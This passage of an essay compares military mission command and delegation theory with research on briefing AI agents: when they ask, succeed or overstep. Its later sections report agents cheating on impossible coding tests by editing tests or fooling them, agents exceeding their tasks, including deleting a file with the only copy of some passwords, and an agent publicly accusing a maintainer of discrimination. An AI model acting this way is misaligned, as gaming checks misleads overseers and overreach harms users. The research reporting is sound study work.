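Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the difference in aims is extreme. This seems to count against the practice of announcing an action and proceeding unless stopped, which gives the superior a veto. But in the simple model the superior knows only what the subordinate reports, whereas a commander who hears such an announcement often knows something the subordinate does not, such as where the artillery is about to fire.

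Delegation is not always best. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* examines a minister who hears a junior official's information through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can make the information more useful, and for some differences in aims the minister does better to keep the decision. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek note in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that many firms centralize when they need more coordination. But local managers in their model have private information and choose strategically what to tell others, so a central office that takes over their decisions still has to get honest reports from them. A river crossing may be easier to control centrally, since headquarters already knows much of what matters, such as which unit is due on which bridge.

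How far Dessein's result applies to AI agents depends on whether they distort their reports to get the decisions they want. There is some evidence that an agent's aims can differ from its user's, but an agent that wants too much checking could still describe the records accurately. The user could then read the report and choose the right share of records to check.

### When a check-in is worth its cost

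The model can also show when an agent should stop and ask. The following illustration uses invented numbers and goes beyond what Holmström and Dessein did.

Suppose that the agent, besides having a bias of *b*, sometimes misreads the user's intent. The misreading makes its choice too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of *s*. Acting without asking then costs *b*² + *s*² on average. A check-in costs *c*, which covers the user's time and the delay, and always produces the right answer. The agent should act if

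*b*² + *s*² < *c*.

Let *b* = 0.1, *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.03. The expected loss from acting is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which is more than the 0.03 lost by checking in, so the agent should ask. If the user writes a better brief that cuts *s* to 0.1, the expected loss from acting falls to 0.02 and the agent should go ahead. But if there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that acting causes a loss of 50, perhaps by destroying records that nobody can recover, the expected loss rises by 0.05 to 0.07, and the agent should ask even with the better brief.

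If 0.03 stands for three minutes of the user's time, the loss of 50 is about 83 hours of work. The better brief saves one minute per decision because the agent acts (0.02) instead of asking (0.03), so it would take sixty such decisions to recover an hour spent improving the brief. Spending that hour is worthwhile for a job that runs every night, but probably not for one that runs once and involves five surprises.

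With everything else as in the last case, the agent should act without asking only if the chance of disaster is below one in 5,000, and no brief, however well worded, is likely to give a user that much confidence. Taking away the agent's permission to delete records could remove the risk altogether, which would bring the expected loss from acting back to 0.02. With this stricter limit, the agent could ask less often. If the job does need a deletion, the user can reserve that step and leave the rest to the agent.

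A better brief doesn't correct the agent's bias either, at least in this model. If *b* is above about 0.17, *b*² alone is more than 0.03, so the agent should ask, however well it understands what the user wants. The user would need to cap its choices or use a different agent.

Much depends on the consequences of a delay, as with the Army's rule for acting in doubt, and for an agent working overnight these vary with the hour. A question at 5 p.m. may take the manager three minutes to answer, while the same question at 3 a.m. means waking someone up or waiting until morning.

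The calculation assumes that the check-in gets the right answer, which is often too optimistic. Users are inconsistent, and a tired one may approve whatever the agent proposes. The user may also have only the agent's description to go on, and then Dessein's problem returns. As a rough guide, a biased report at *b* = 0.1 would add about 0.031 to the 0.03 for the interruption, for a total loss of 0.061, compared with 0.05 for acting under the original brief. An agent that asks a question should therefore attach the evidence, such as twenty of the records that failed the comparison, so the user can judge them directly.

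The calculation also treats each decision as separate, although the fortieth question in one evening probably annoys the user more than the first. It also assumes that somebody knows *b* and *s*. The agent may judge them poorly, as some of the staff in Leggatt's exercise misjudged their own understanding, but a user can estimate both by running the kind of surprise test that Shattuck designed. If, over fifty trials, the agent spends an average of 0.1 more of the night on checking than the user wanted, its bias *b* is 0.1, and the spread of its choices around that average gives *s*. A large spread is a reason to rewrite the brief, and a large bias is a reason to lower the cap.

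## Whether armies that rely on intent fight better

A commander who delegates accepts that subordinates will make some bad decisions in return for faster and better-informed ones. Armies that teach mission command believe they gain overall. The U.S. Army bases this belief partly on "the patterns of military history", but the history in its 2019 manual is mostly examples that its writers chose.

### The manual's examples

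The manual's main example of initiative is the scattered American paratroopers in Sicily in July 1943, who, with a fraction of their planned strength, overcame a group of 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads. The account comes from a 2016 article on a popular military website, and it leaves out a part of the operation that could support an argument for tight control. Two nights after the first drop, American gunners mistook a second wave of American transport planes for the enemy. One gun opened fire, others joined in, and they shot down 23 of the planes.

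The manual also cites the "thunder runs" of April 2003, in which American armoured columns drove into Baghdad. It quotes David Perkins, who commanded the brigade involved, crediting his superiors' clear intent and their trust in subordinates. He was well placed to know how much freedom he had, but less well placed to know whether a tightly controlled brigade would have failed against such a weak defence. (The manual is careless about history in smaller ways too. It dates the battle of Jena to 1809 and mentions a "Franco-Russian War" of 1870.)

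To judge the method, we need to know how often armies delegated and lost, and how often they kept tight control and won, as well as how often they delegated and won. Hill and Niemi, who call the manual's historical argument misleading, offer some of the missing cases. They count George Custer, who died with much of his regiment at the Little Bighorn in 1876, as a practitioner of mission command. In the seventeenth century, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus won battles by drilling musketeers to fire together under closer control than their enemies used. Lythgoe adds Kursk in 1943, where German initiative made little difference against a defence the Soviets had spent months preparing.

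### Battles that nobody had ordered

Initiative also caused the Prussians trouble in the Franco-Prussian War, the war that made their method famous. On August 6, 1870, General Georg von Kameke believed that the French were leaving the heights at Spicheren and attacked with a single division, but a whole French corps was there. Neighbouring Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched to help without waiting for orders, and by evening the French had withdrawn. The Prussians lost almost 5,000 men, more than the French did, and the battle disrupted Moltke's plan to trap the French army near the river Saar.

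On the same day at Wörth, probing attacks by forward units grew into a full battle. Crown Prince Frederick, who commanded the army there, had not meant to fight until the next day and sent an order to break off. General Hugo von Kirchbach kept fighting because he thought stopping would give the French a victory. The Germans won but suffered more than 10,000 casualties.

Kameke's initiative got him into trouble at Spicheren, and other Prussian commanders rescued him by coming to his aid on their own initiative. French divisions within reach of the battle arrived too late to help. An army whose commanders march to the sound of the guns can survive an occasional mistake like Kameke's, provided that it has more troops nearby than the enemy. Against a larger or quicker opponent, the same habit might have sent Prussian divisions into a defeat one at a time.

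Loose control hurt the Israeli army in Sinai in 1956. The army had modelled its tactics on the German army's and delegated more than the Germans did. Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, described pointing to the Suez Canal on a map and telling a commander to get there in 48 hours and not to signal for more men or vehicles. The brigades fought almost independently. One watched while two others struggled to take an objective, and units often fired on their own side. Israel won, but Dayan later wrote that the army's capacity for misadventure had been "limitless".

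The Israelis then tightened control. In the war of June 1967, division commanders made sure that brigades supported one another, and higher headquarters coordinated the divisions. Lythgoe describes the results as spectacular. This is one of the better comparisons available, because the same army fought the same enemy in the same desert with a different level of control. But on the first morning of the 1967 war, the Israeli air force also destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground, which would have helped under any system of command.

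Two divisions in the 1967 campaign allow a closer comparison. Israel Tal's division drove along the coast towards El Arish, and faulty intelligence forced it to improvise until the battle barely resembled the plan. Ariel Sharon's division attacked the fortified position at Umm-Qatef with a tightly controlled plan. Both succeeded, which fits the U.S. Army's advice to loosen control in a pursuit and tighten it for a river crossing.

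### Comparisons between armies

Grauer (2017), in *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power*, takes a more systematic approach by applying research on organizations to armies. This research suggests that uncertainty hurts performance, and that large organizations in fast-changing conditions can reduce the harm by giving each manager fewer people to oversee and letting people lower down make more decisions.

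His main example is the battle of Liaoyang in 1904, which the Japanese won against a larger Russian force in well-prepared positions. Each Japanese officer directed at most three subordinates, and junior officers had wide authority over how to attack. The Russian commander, Alexei Kuropatkin, formally had eight subordinates and often went around them to give orders to the front line. At one point he personally moved half a battery of artillery. His officers could not respond to Japanese attacks without his permission. In trying to follow everything, he misjudged the strength of his own forces and ordered a retreat.

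The case fits the theory well, but it cannot separate the effects of the theory's two parts. The Japanese system combined more freedom with more attention from above, because an officer with three subordinates can watch each of them closely. Kuropatkin's habits may also have hurt the Russians because he judged badly. *Commanding Military Power* (Grauer, 2016) develops the argument at book length and reports similar patterns in wars from the Mongol conquests to Iraq in 2003. These cases are more varied than the ones in army manuals, but a researcher still had to choose them and decide how centralized each army was.

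Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) treats delegation as one part of a broader way of fighting. It argues that since the First World War, troops have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while others suppress the enemy. Officers cannot direct every scattered group, so junior leaders have to make many decisions themselves. Biddle supports this with studies of three battles between 1918 and 1991, statistics on twentieth-century wars and a computer simulation of a tank battle. He finds that this way of fighting explains results better than numbers or technology alone. He did not measure delegation separately from the other parts of the method, such as cover and dispersion, so his work does not show how much delegation contributes to winning.

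Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines why some authoritarian states fight well and others badly. Rulers who fear a coup tend to centralize command, restrict training, promote loyal officers over able ones and discourage units from talking to one another. The book's most useful case is Iraq in its war with Iran, because the Iraqi army changed partway through. After serious defeats in 1986, Saddam Hussein relaxed these restrictions for some units, and those units then fought much better.

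It is less clear that delegation caused the improvement. The military analyst Kenneth Pollack attributes the Iraqi victories of 1988 to detailed scripts that the general staff wrote and the troops rehearsed repeatedly. If he is right, Saddam gave more freedom to his generals, who then gave very little to their captains. Better training and promotion would help an army whether its captains followed scripts or made their own decisions. Talmadge offers strong evidence that a ruler harms an army by keeping competent officers from doing their jobs, but little evidence on whether a competent general should let a company commander choose the route.

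### Experiments with teams

Researchers can assign teams of people to work under different command systems, which they cannot do with armies in combat. Several experiments use ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players receive 68 clues about a fictional terrorist plot. No player gets enough clues to solve the problem alone, so they have to share them to work out who will attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen.

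*Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) compared two ways of organizing the players, a hierarchy and an "edge" organization. The hierarchy had a leader, four team leaders and three analysts under each team leader. Each team worked on one of the four questions and could see only the shared screen for that question. In the edge organization, nobody was in charge and everyone could see all four screens. The 68 participants, mostly graduate students with military or government experience, formed four groups that played four times each.

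Players in leaderless groups gave their answers about nine minutes sooner on average, and their accuracy was about the same. But some groups could also exchange handwritten postcards with their current theories of the plot, and this made a large difference. Converting the reported speed scores into minutes gives these average times to an answer:

| | Without postcards | With postcards |
|---|---|---|
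| Hierarchy | 34 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Leaderless | 36 minutes | 34 minutes |

The leaderless groups' advantage came entirely from the sessions with postcards, in which members of a hierarchy could write only to their immediate superiors and subordinates. Without postcards, the hierarchy was as fast as the leaderless group, but the leaderless players were mainly doctoral students, while those in the hierarchy mainly had experience in special operations or intelligence. Better evidence comes from two groups that had postcards and switched arrangements halfway through. The one that moved into a hierarchy took about 22 minutes longer in its next session, and the one that moved out of a hierarchy took about 14 minutes less.

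Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, ran the game with 136 students and also varied trust within the groups. Before play, they told some groups that their members were able and shared information freely, and warned others to expect people who withheld clues, spread false information or did no work. The leaderless groups that heard the encouraging message were the fastest and most accurate. Among groups that heard the warning, hierarchies were faster than leaderless groups and about equally accurate. In hierarchies, trust made no difference to accuracy and seemed to slow players down, a surprising result that needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

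The interaction between trust and structure is plausible, but less certain than the statistics suggest. The researchers analysed the 136 players as separate cases, although the players worked in only eight teams of 17. One unusually good team could account for much of any difference.

Alberts, Bernier and Manso (2013), in *International Multi-Experimentation Analysis on C2 Agility*, combined six sets of computer simulations from five NATO countries. They ranked five command arrangements from "conflicted", in which units do not coordinate at all, to "edge". They ran each arrangement under many conditions, such as slow networks or low trust, and calculated how often it succeeded. The average score was 0.09 for conflicted, 0.14 for "de-conflicted", 0.20 for "coordinated", 0.39 for "collaborative" and 0.59 for edge.

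The difference is large and consistent, but much of it may come from how the researchers built the simulations. Arrangements nearer the edge end give units more information and more contact with one another, as well as more authority. Three of the six simulations were versions of ELICIT, where the whole task is to bring scattered information together, so an arrangement that lets everyone see everything has an advantage. In separate runs with software players, Manso found that the coordinated arrangement, in the middle of the range, achieved the most for the effort it used. The NATO group behind this work first treated edge as the goal but, according to NATO, later accepted that it is sometimes not the best approach.

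Hierarchy did better in other simulations. *Exploring hierarchy in dynamic environments* (2024) describes a model by Stan Rhodes and colleagues in which teams with a manager usually did better than teams without one, as long as workers could judge the manager's input for themselves when deciding what to do. These managed teams are closer to mission command than the leaderless ELICIT groups, since mission command keeps the commander. *Robustness of decentralized decision-making architectures in command and control systems* (2022) describes the link between decentralization and steady performance in varied conditions as "not well established".

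None of these experiments gave the players a commander's intent and then made the plan fail. Shattuck's study did, but it had no comparison group. Adding one to that design would answer the question far more directly. An army could do this at a training centre by giving half of its battalions full orders and the other half mission orders for the same exercise.

### Ukraine and Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 seemed at first to provide the missing test of mission command. Many Russian soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war, so they could hardly have known the purpose of their orders. Russian columns kept to their routes as the plan collapsed, and small Ukrainian units ambushed them, apparently on their own initiative. Several Russian generals died after going to the front to sort out problems. Western commentators credited the training that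 NATO countries had given Ukraine since 2014 and concluded that mission command had beaten Soviet-style control.

The Russian failure at Kyiv had other causes. The Ukrainians were defending their own country on ground they knew, and the Russians had sent too few troops, with poor supplies, because they expected light resistance. In a study, the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, attributed much of the Ukrainian success to massed artillery fire, which depends on coordination at least as much as on initiative.

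Ukrainian command was also often centralized. Many senior officers had trained in the Soviet system or under people who had, and soldiers complained throughout the war about superiors who dictated small actions or refused permission to retreat. In May 2025, Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, publicly asked to leave his post in protest at what he called stupid tasks. For much of the war, temporary headquarters controlled brigades their staff barely knew, which Ukraine began to address in 2025 by creating permanent corps. These complaints do not show how common the problem was, because officers with sensible superiors seldom make the news, but they do show that the war was not simply between a decentralized army and a centralized one.

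Russia's record after 2022 does not fit that picture either. Its army kept tight central control, learned from some of its mistakes and gained ground in 2024 and 2025, though with terrible casualties. A centralized army with more soldiers and shells can outlast a more flexible one. The war supports the narrower conclusion that troops who do not know why they have been sent somewhere do badly when the plan fails in the first few days.

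### Armies that preach mission command

American officers have doubted whether their own army practises mission command. In 2019, Stephen Townsend, the general in charge of U.S. Army training and doctrine, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The U.S. Army reported that Mark Milley, then its chief of staff, said, "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it".

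Part of the confusion came from the manuals. Ryan Alexander, a major at the U.S. Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, counted five rewrites of one manual between 2003 and 2020. He also noted that Townsend ended an article meant to clarify mission command by calling it "just good leadership", a definition that would leave little need for a doctrine.

The charge of insincerity has more to do with life in barracks. Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels writing in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reviewed 52 student research papers on mission command and found that the students blamed excessive bureaucracy at home bases. Soldiers must fill in a risk-planning worksheet before travelling on leave, even though they may one day have to decide alone whether to attack. When something goes wrong, the army usually adds a checklist and requires approval from a higher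 level. Each addition may be reasonable, but soldiers don't get promoted for removing them.

Commanders' low opinion of their subordinates makes this worse. In focus groups, lieutenant colonels, colonels and senior sergeants doubted that the captains, majors and mid-level sergeants below them had the expertise to run training at home. The senior leaders may have been right, since officers who have spent years at war have had little practice at it. But their subordinates will stay inexperienced if they are not allowed to run training.

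Lythgoe suggests that the Army also selects for caution. Officers chosen for the Army War College scored lower than the general population on openness to experience, a personality trait associated with willingness to take risks, and those chosen for brigade command scored lower still. The trait is only loosely related to how someone commands, so this is weak evidence.

The student papers and focus groups cannot show how widespread the problem is. Students who choose to write about mission command may well have a grievance, and the focus groups heard from superiors about subordinates but not from subordinates about superiors. Still, the generals who ran the Army agreed with the complaint, even though agreeing was against their interest. The problem also weakens any comparison that sorts armies by doctrine, because an army with a good manual on mission command may fight much as its rivals do.

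### Communications and jamming

A general in 1870 could not have directed a company twenty miles away, but modern communications make this possible. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* argues that constant contact and live drone video left a generation of leaders always wanting more information and moved decisions several levels above where they belonged. Junior officers came to resent the interference and then to depend on it. In Ukraine, commanders on both sides have watched assaults by a handful of soldiers by drone and told individuals by radio which trench to enter.

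This is not always a mistake. A drone operator may see a machine gun that the soldiers on the ground cannot, and Hill and Niemi point out that distant headquarters can also detect radio signals and other things that human senses can't. It does harm when an officer who can see one squad very well neglects the other thirty. This can happen without video, as it did to Kuropatkin with his half-battery.

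Advocates of mission command reply that a capable enemy will jam radios and disrupt satellite navigation, as both Russia and Ukraine have done on a large scale. They argue that an officer who has always waited for instructions will be helpless when the instructions stop. Townsend therefore wanted orders simple enough for subordinates to carry out without continuous contact.

This is a good argument for preparing subordinates to act alone, but it does not show that they will act well. Jamming also cuts a company off from its neighbours, its artillery and news of the wider battle, which it needs to use its freedom sensibly. Bernier, Chan and colleagues (2013) point out in *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space* that a force that means to collaborate cannot do so once an attack has destroyed its network. The edge teams that did so well in the simulations relied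 on sharing information freely. A force that expects jamming would need the older kind of delegation, in which a subordinate works from an intent learned beforehand and may hear nothing more for a day. Lythgoe warns that this has a limit too, because a shared picture of the battle goes out of date as events move on. Units that cannot communicate will gradually start to act on different pictures.

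### When the method helps

The evidence supports relying on intent under certain conditions, but it does not show that armies which do so generally fight better, and nobody has produced a credible estimate of how much difference it makes. Delegation helps most when the situation changes faster than reports and orders can travel, when the people on the spot are competent, and when a unit can do something useful without precise help from others. Tal's advance met these conditions, as did the landings in Sicily once the wind had scattered the paratroopers. Delegation helps least against a prepared defence that only a well-timed combination of forces can break, or when subordinates do not trust one another.

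Extreme centralization has the worst record of the approaches considered here. Kuropatkin at Liaoyang and Saddam before 1986 kept decisions for themselves that they could not make well. It is harder to say whether an army with sensible central control, like Israel's in 1967, would gain from loosening it further.

NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility*, like the U.S. Army's manual, recommends that forces change their approach as the situation changes. That seems right, but moving from freedom to tight control may be easier than the reverse. Officers with years of practice making decisions can follow a strict timetable for a day if they see the point of it, but officers who have only followed timetables cannot learn judgement that quickly. This is a reason to train for more freedom than most operations will need. However, the ELICIT players had more trouble adapting to a hierarchy than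 leaving one, and Kleist's officers did not take well to tight control in the Ardennes either.

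## What happens when AI agents are told the purpose of a task

Testing a brief on an AI agent is far cheaper than testing an order on a battalion. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers removed information from a task or reworded its instructions, then counted how often agents asked questions, succeeded or overstepped. Fuller briefs sometimes led to both fewer questions and better work. But the researchers mostly varied the instructions about what to produce, what to work on and what to leave alone. No known published experiment adds only the reason for a task, which is the part of a brief closest to a commander's intent.

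An agent that knows the purpose of a task might ask fewer questions, make better choices when something unexpected happens, and do unwanted things because they seem to serve the purpose. An experiment has to measure these effects separately, because counting only questions would make an agent that never asks any look ideal.

### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on check-ins in real use, covering the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code usually worked for only about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by a person. But the longest one in a thousand stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it,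 and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic also took 500,000 occasions when the agent stopped and 500,000 when a person interrupted it, and had Claude sort them by reason. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
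| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A statement of purpose could plausibly reduce how often agents stop to offer a choice, clarify a request or get approval. Such stops make up 59 per cent of the total, but the reduction would be smaller than that because users will want to make some of those choices themselves. A statement of purpose also wouldn't help an agent that stops because it needs a password or a test result.

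Permission settings cause a different kind of check-in. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, and users eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. The requests appear whatever the brief contains, so a user who wants fewer has to change the settings.

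Newcomers to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models, better briefs and more trusting users could all have contributed, but the data cannot separate their effects, and Anthropic has since replaced the models involved.

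### Fuller briefs and fewer questions

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that detail reduces questions. The researchers took 500 reports of real software problems and had an AI model write a vaguer summary of each, leaving out details such as error messages and code. They then randomly gave agents either the full report or the summary, and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56 per cent of the summaries and 8 per cent of the full reports. When it was told that asking was critical to success, the figures were 82 and 3 per cent. In a separate experiment, every model solved more problems from the full reports than from the summaries, so the extra detail reduced questions without increasing mistakes.

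This works only with an agent that notices when information is missing. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 43 per cent of the summaries and 46 per cent of the full reports, which is no better than asking at random. Qwen 3 Coder never asked about either. A fuller brief can still improve the work of an agent that never asks questions.

Asking questions made up for much, but not all, of what agents lost without a full brief. When the researchers required agents to question a simulated user who had the full report, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the report itself, and the older Claude models reached up to 80 per cent of theirs. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with newer models and longer tasks. The researchers selected 100 tasks that several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, could solve in at least one of three attempts,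 and removed one or two pieces of information from each. Opus 4.5 then solved 47 per cent of the tasks, or 78 per cent when it could question a simulated user.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when told that the user was busy. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told the user was sitting and waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The agent dropped its less useful questions first, so each remaining question helped more on average. But the total benefit of asking fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points on a measure of partial progress. Unlike a more complete brief, an instruction to ask less leaves the agent to guess at whatever is missing.

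These models are no longer current. Among newer ones, the more common fault seems to be asking too little, or asking about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench*, published in October 2026, tested agents that use a computer on behalf of users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On its information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model exceeded 5 per cent. Only 24 per cent of all the models' questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53 per cent concerned one that the user had already stated, so adding to the brief would not obviously help with those. The rest concerned no requirement at all.

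Two other benchmarks show similar gaps. The best phone-operating agent in *iPrefBench* (2026) asked for only 44.3 per cent of the information that only the user could supply. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models succeeded on 75 to 89 per cent of tasks with complete information, but on only 4 to 24 per cent if they had to judge when to ask for it. Training might narrow this gap. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success in software work, and uses the results to design training that rewards useful questions.

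Telling agents when to check in with the user has a large effect on how often they do. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that required an action, agents whose user wanted to review the action first asked a question in 78 per cent of cases, mostly to confirm the action, compared with 16 per cent when the user told them to go ahead. A test of the effect of a stated purpose would have to keep such instructions constant, because differences in them could obscure the result.

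### Asking before the work begins

The earlier an agent gets an answer, the more of its work that answer can guide. If the agent moving customer records learns only at 3 a.m. that it should have left out closed accounts, it may have to redo hours of copying.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave agents tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it partway through, without letting the agents ask. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, according to how much of the work had passed when the information arrived:

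| Missing information | In the brief | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tool-use tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Goal, in software repairs | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Goal, in office tasks | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Data source, in tool-use tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it in the brief, but most of the benefit was gone if the agent learned it 30 per cent of the way through. That result rests on only 18 combinations of task and model. In software repairs, even a very late answer helped a good deal. In office tasks, timing made no clear difference, probably because agents usually failed even with a complete brief. The researchers defined the goal as what the agent should deliver, such as which summary to write and how long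 it should be, and did not test the effect of telling the agent why it was wanted.

When the agents could choose when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, with the first coming on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Agents also wasted more effort the later they received the missing information. When it arrived 90 per cent of the way through an office task, up to 22 per cent of the agent's earlier actions were ones it would not have taken with a complete brief.

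Early questions can therefore prevent later interruptions, but perhaps less often than one might expect. If an agent would have guessed instead of asking later, the early question prevents a mistake rather than an interruption. Nobody seems to have counted how many interruptions early questions prevent.

The best time for an agent to ask questions is probably after it has looked around and before it has changed anything. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. It got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. The agent moving customer records could read both databases at 5 p.m., notice the 2,000 records that belong to no known customer, and ask about them while the manager is still at work. But it could not ask in advance about a fault that appears at 1 a.m.

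Users have fewer chances to correct an agent that works alone for hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a shift from correcting agents during the work to setting constraints beforehand or stopping them after they have done something unwanted. It is easier to set better constraints at the start than to step in after something has gone wrong.

### Choices after a surprise

Briefing an agent is hardest when the task cannot be completed as written. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created that situation by altering programming tasks so that a test contradicted the written specification. An agent that correctly followed the specification would fail the test. It could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the test or writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer.

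The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, all of which forbade changing the tests. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, cheated on more than 85 per cent of a set of short tasks. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent and o3 on 33 per cent. The agents performed about equally well on the original, possible tasks with all four versions.

The strictest version told the agent to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if it found a flawed one, and not to change the code just to pass it. The second-strictest version contained the sentence closest to a commander's intent, which said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing flawed tests, but the strictest version omitted it. The lowest cheating rates therefore came from telling the agent how to handle a particular problem, and did not depend on telling it what mattered most.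 Such an instruction is useful when the user can foresee the problem, but a commander's intent is supposed to help with problems nobody foresaw.

Wording had less effect on larger software repairs. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent. An option to hand the task to a person reduced cheating much more in the OpenAI models, from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. For some agents, a good way to check in with a person may prevent more bad choices than a better description of the task.

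Those rates don't fit newer models, at least for editing the tests, the crudest form of cheating. In September 2026, Zhang reran seven of the larger tasks with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash (*The Troy Moment*). When the contradictory test was the only complication, no agent edited a protected test in 46 valid runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be several per cent. Zhang also counted only edits to the tests, while the earlier rates included code written to fool them.

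Wording still changed how the runs ended. Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a person in all 13 runs that used Zhang's own instructions, which described the tests in some detail as frozen and out of scope. It did so in none of the seven runs that used wording from *ImpossibleBench*, which told it to stop. It respected the limit in both cases, but a manager arriving in the morning would much rather find a report than a job that has stopped without one.

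None of this tests whether a purpose helps an agent find another way to reach the result, as a company might find a ford when the bridge is down. Stating values helped people in the simulated police work described earlier, and it may help agents too, but the impossible programming tasks could not show whether it does because there was no other way to reach the result.

### When a purpose seems to license more

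Telling an agent the purpose of a task can make unrequested actions look reasonable to it. If a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, the agent should produce a list. If the user adds that the aim is an empty inbox, the agent might conclude that deleting the emails would be more helpful. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a more extreme case, in which a software project rejected an agent's code because an AI had produced it. The agent looked up the person responsible and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The agent's user presumably wanted the code accepted, but is unlikely to have wanted the post.

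Users complain more about agents overstepping than about needless questions. In the reports sorted by *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5 per cent concerned agents that went beyond the task, 4.2 per cent agents that took a consequential step without asking, and 1.2 per cent agents that asked unnecessarily. The comparison probably understates the trouble needless questions cause, because people are more likely to write about a deleted file than about a minute spent answering a question.

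No experiment has shown that a broad purpose causes overreach, but good evidence shows that leaving out the limits does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 harmless tasks in two versions that differed only in whether they included a paragraph setting out what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9 per cent of runs with that paragraph and 15.8 per cent without it. For two other models in the same software, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 0 to 17.1 per cent and from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent. In one task, an agent that was supposed to tidy a folder also deleted an old file containing the only copy of some passwords.

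The true effect may be smaller. The researchers picked the 76 tasks by hand. When they also varied several other task features at the same time, the difference for the one model they checked shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The software around the model had a larger effect than the paragraph. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, a rival product that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks on average, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

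**Which details matter most.** Ji and colleagues came closest to separating stated intent from other detail. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the thing to act on, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The researchers then looked at the runs in which the agent acted, and counted how often it did what the user wanted and nothing more:

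| What varied in the instruction | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| The intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| The harm a mistake could do | 42.4% | 43.0% |

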